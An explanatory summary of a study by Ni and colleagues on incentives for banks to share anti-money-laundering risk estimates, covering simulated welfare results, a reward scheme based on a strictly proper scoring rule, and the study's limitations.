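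The researchers simulated several arrangements and scored each on welfare, which counts the benefits of stopping crime and the harm from freezing innocent customers' accounts and missing guilty customers. Banks that shared nothing achieved 54% of the best possible welfare. A legal duty to share raised this only to 56%, because banks could comply while understating the risks they saw. A scheme that rewarded honest reports reached 87%.

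When competition is intense, voluntary sharing without such rewards can be worse than no sharing. The banks' biased reports can make the shared detector less accurate than the ones they would have built honestly on their own, and the banks still pay the costs of taking part.

The reward scheme scores each bank's risk estimates once investigators have verified what happened. It uses a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a bank gets its highest expected score by reporting its true estimate. For example, suppose the score is

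1 − (q − y)²,

where q is the reported probability of laundering and y is 1 if laundering occurred and 0 if it did not. A bank that believes the probability is 30% can expect a score of 0.79 if it reports 30%, but only 0.75 if it reports 10%. The scheme gives less credit for outcomes that take longer to verify, and pays for the rewards out of the gains from confirmed cases.

Ni and colleagues also find that the most valuable members of a sharing group are the banks that do the most business with other members. A smaller bank that handles many transfers between the others could therefore contribute more than a large bank whose customers mostly pay one another.

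The welfare figures come from simulations on 1.4 million artificial transactions, so real banks may behave differently. In a small group, a bank may also still gain by slightly distorting its reports, although this incentive shrinks as the group grows. The larger problem is that the rewards depend on verified outcomes. Ni and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that authorities recover less than 1% of laundered money. If investigators never confirm most cases, the scheme can't reward banks for correctly warning about them. Freezing suspicious accounts also stops transactions that banks could have learned more from, much as blocking a payment prevents a later complaint.
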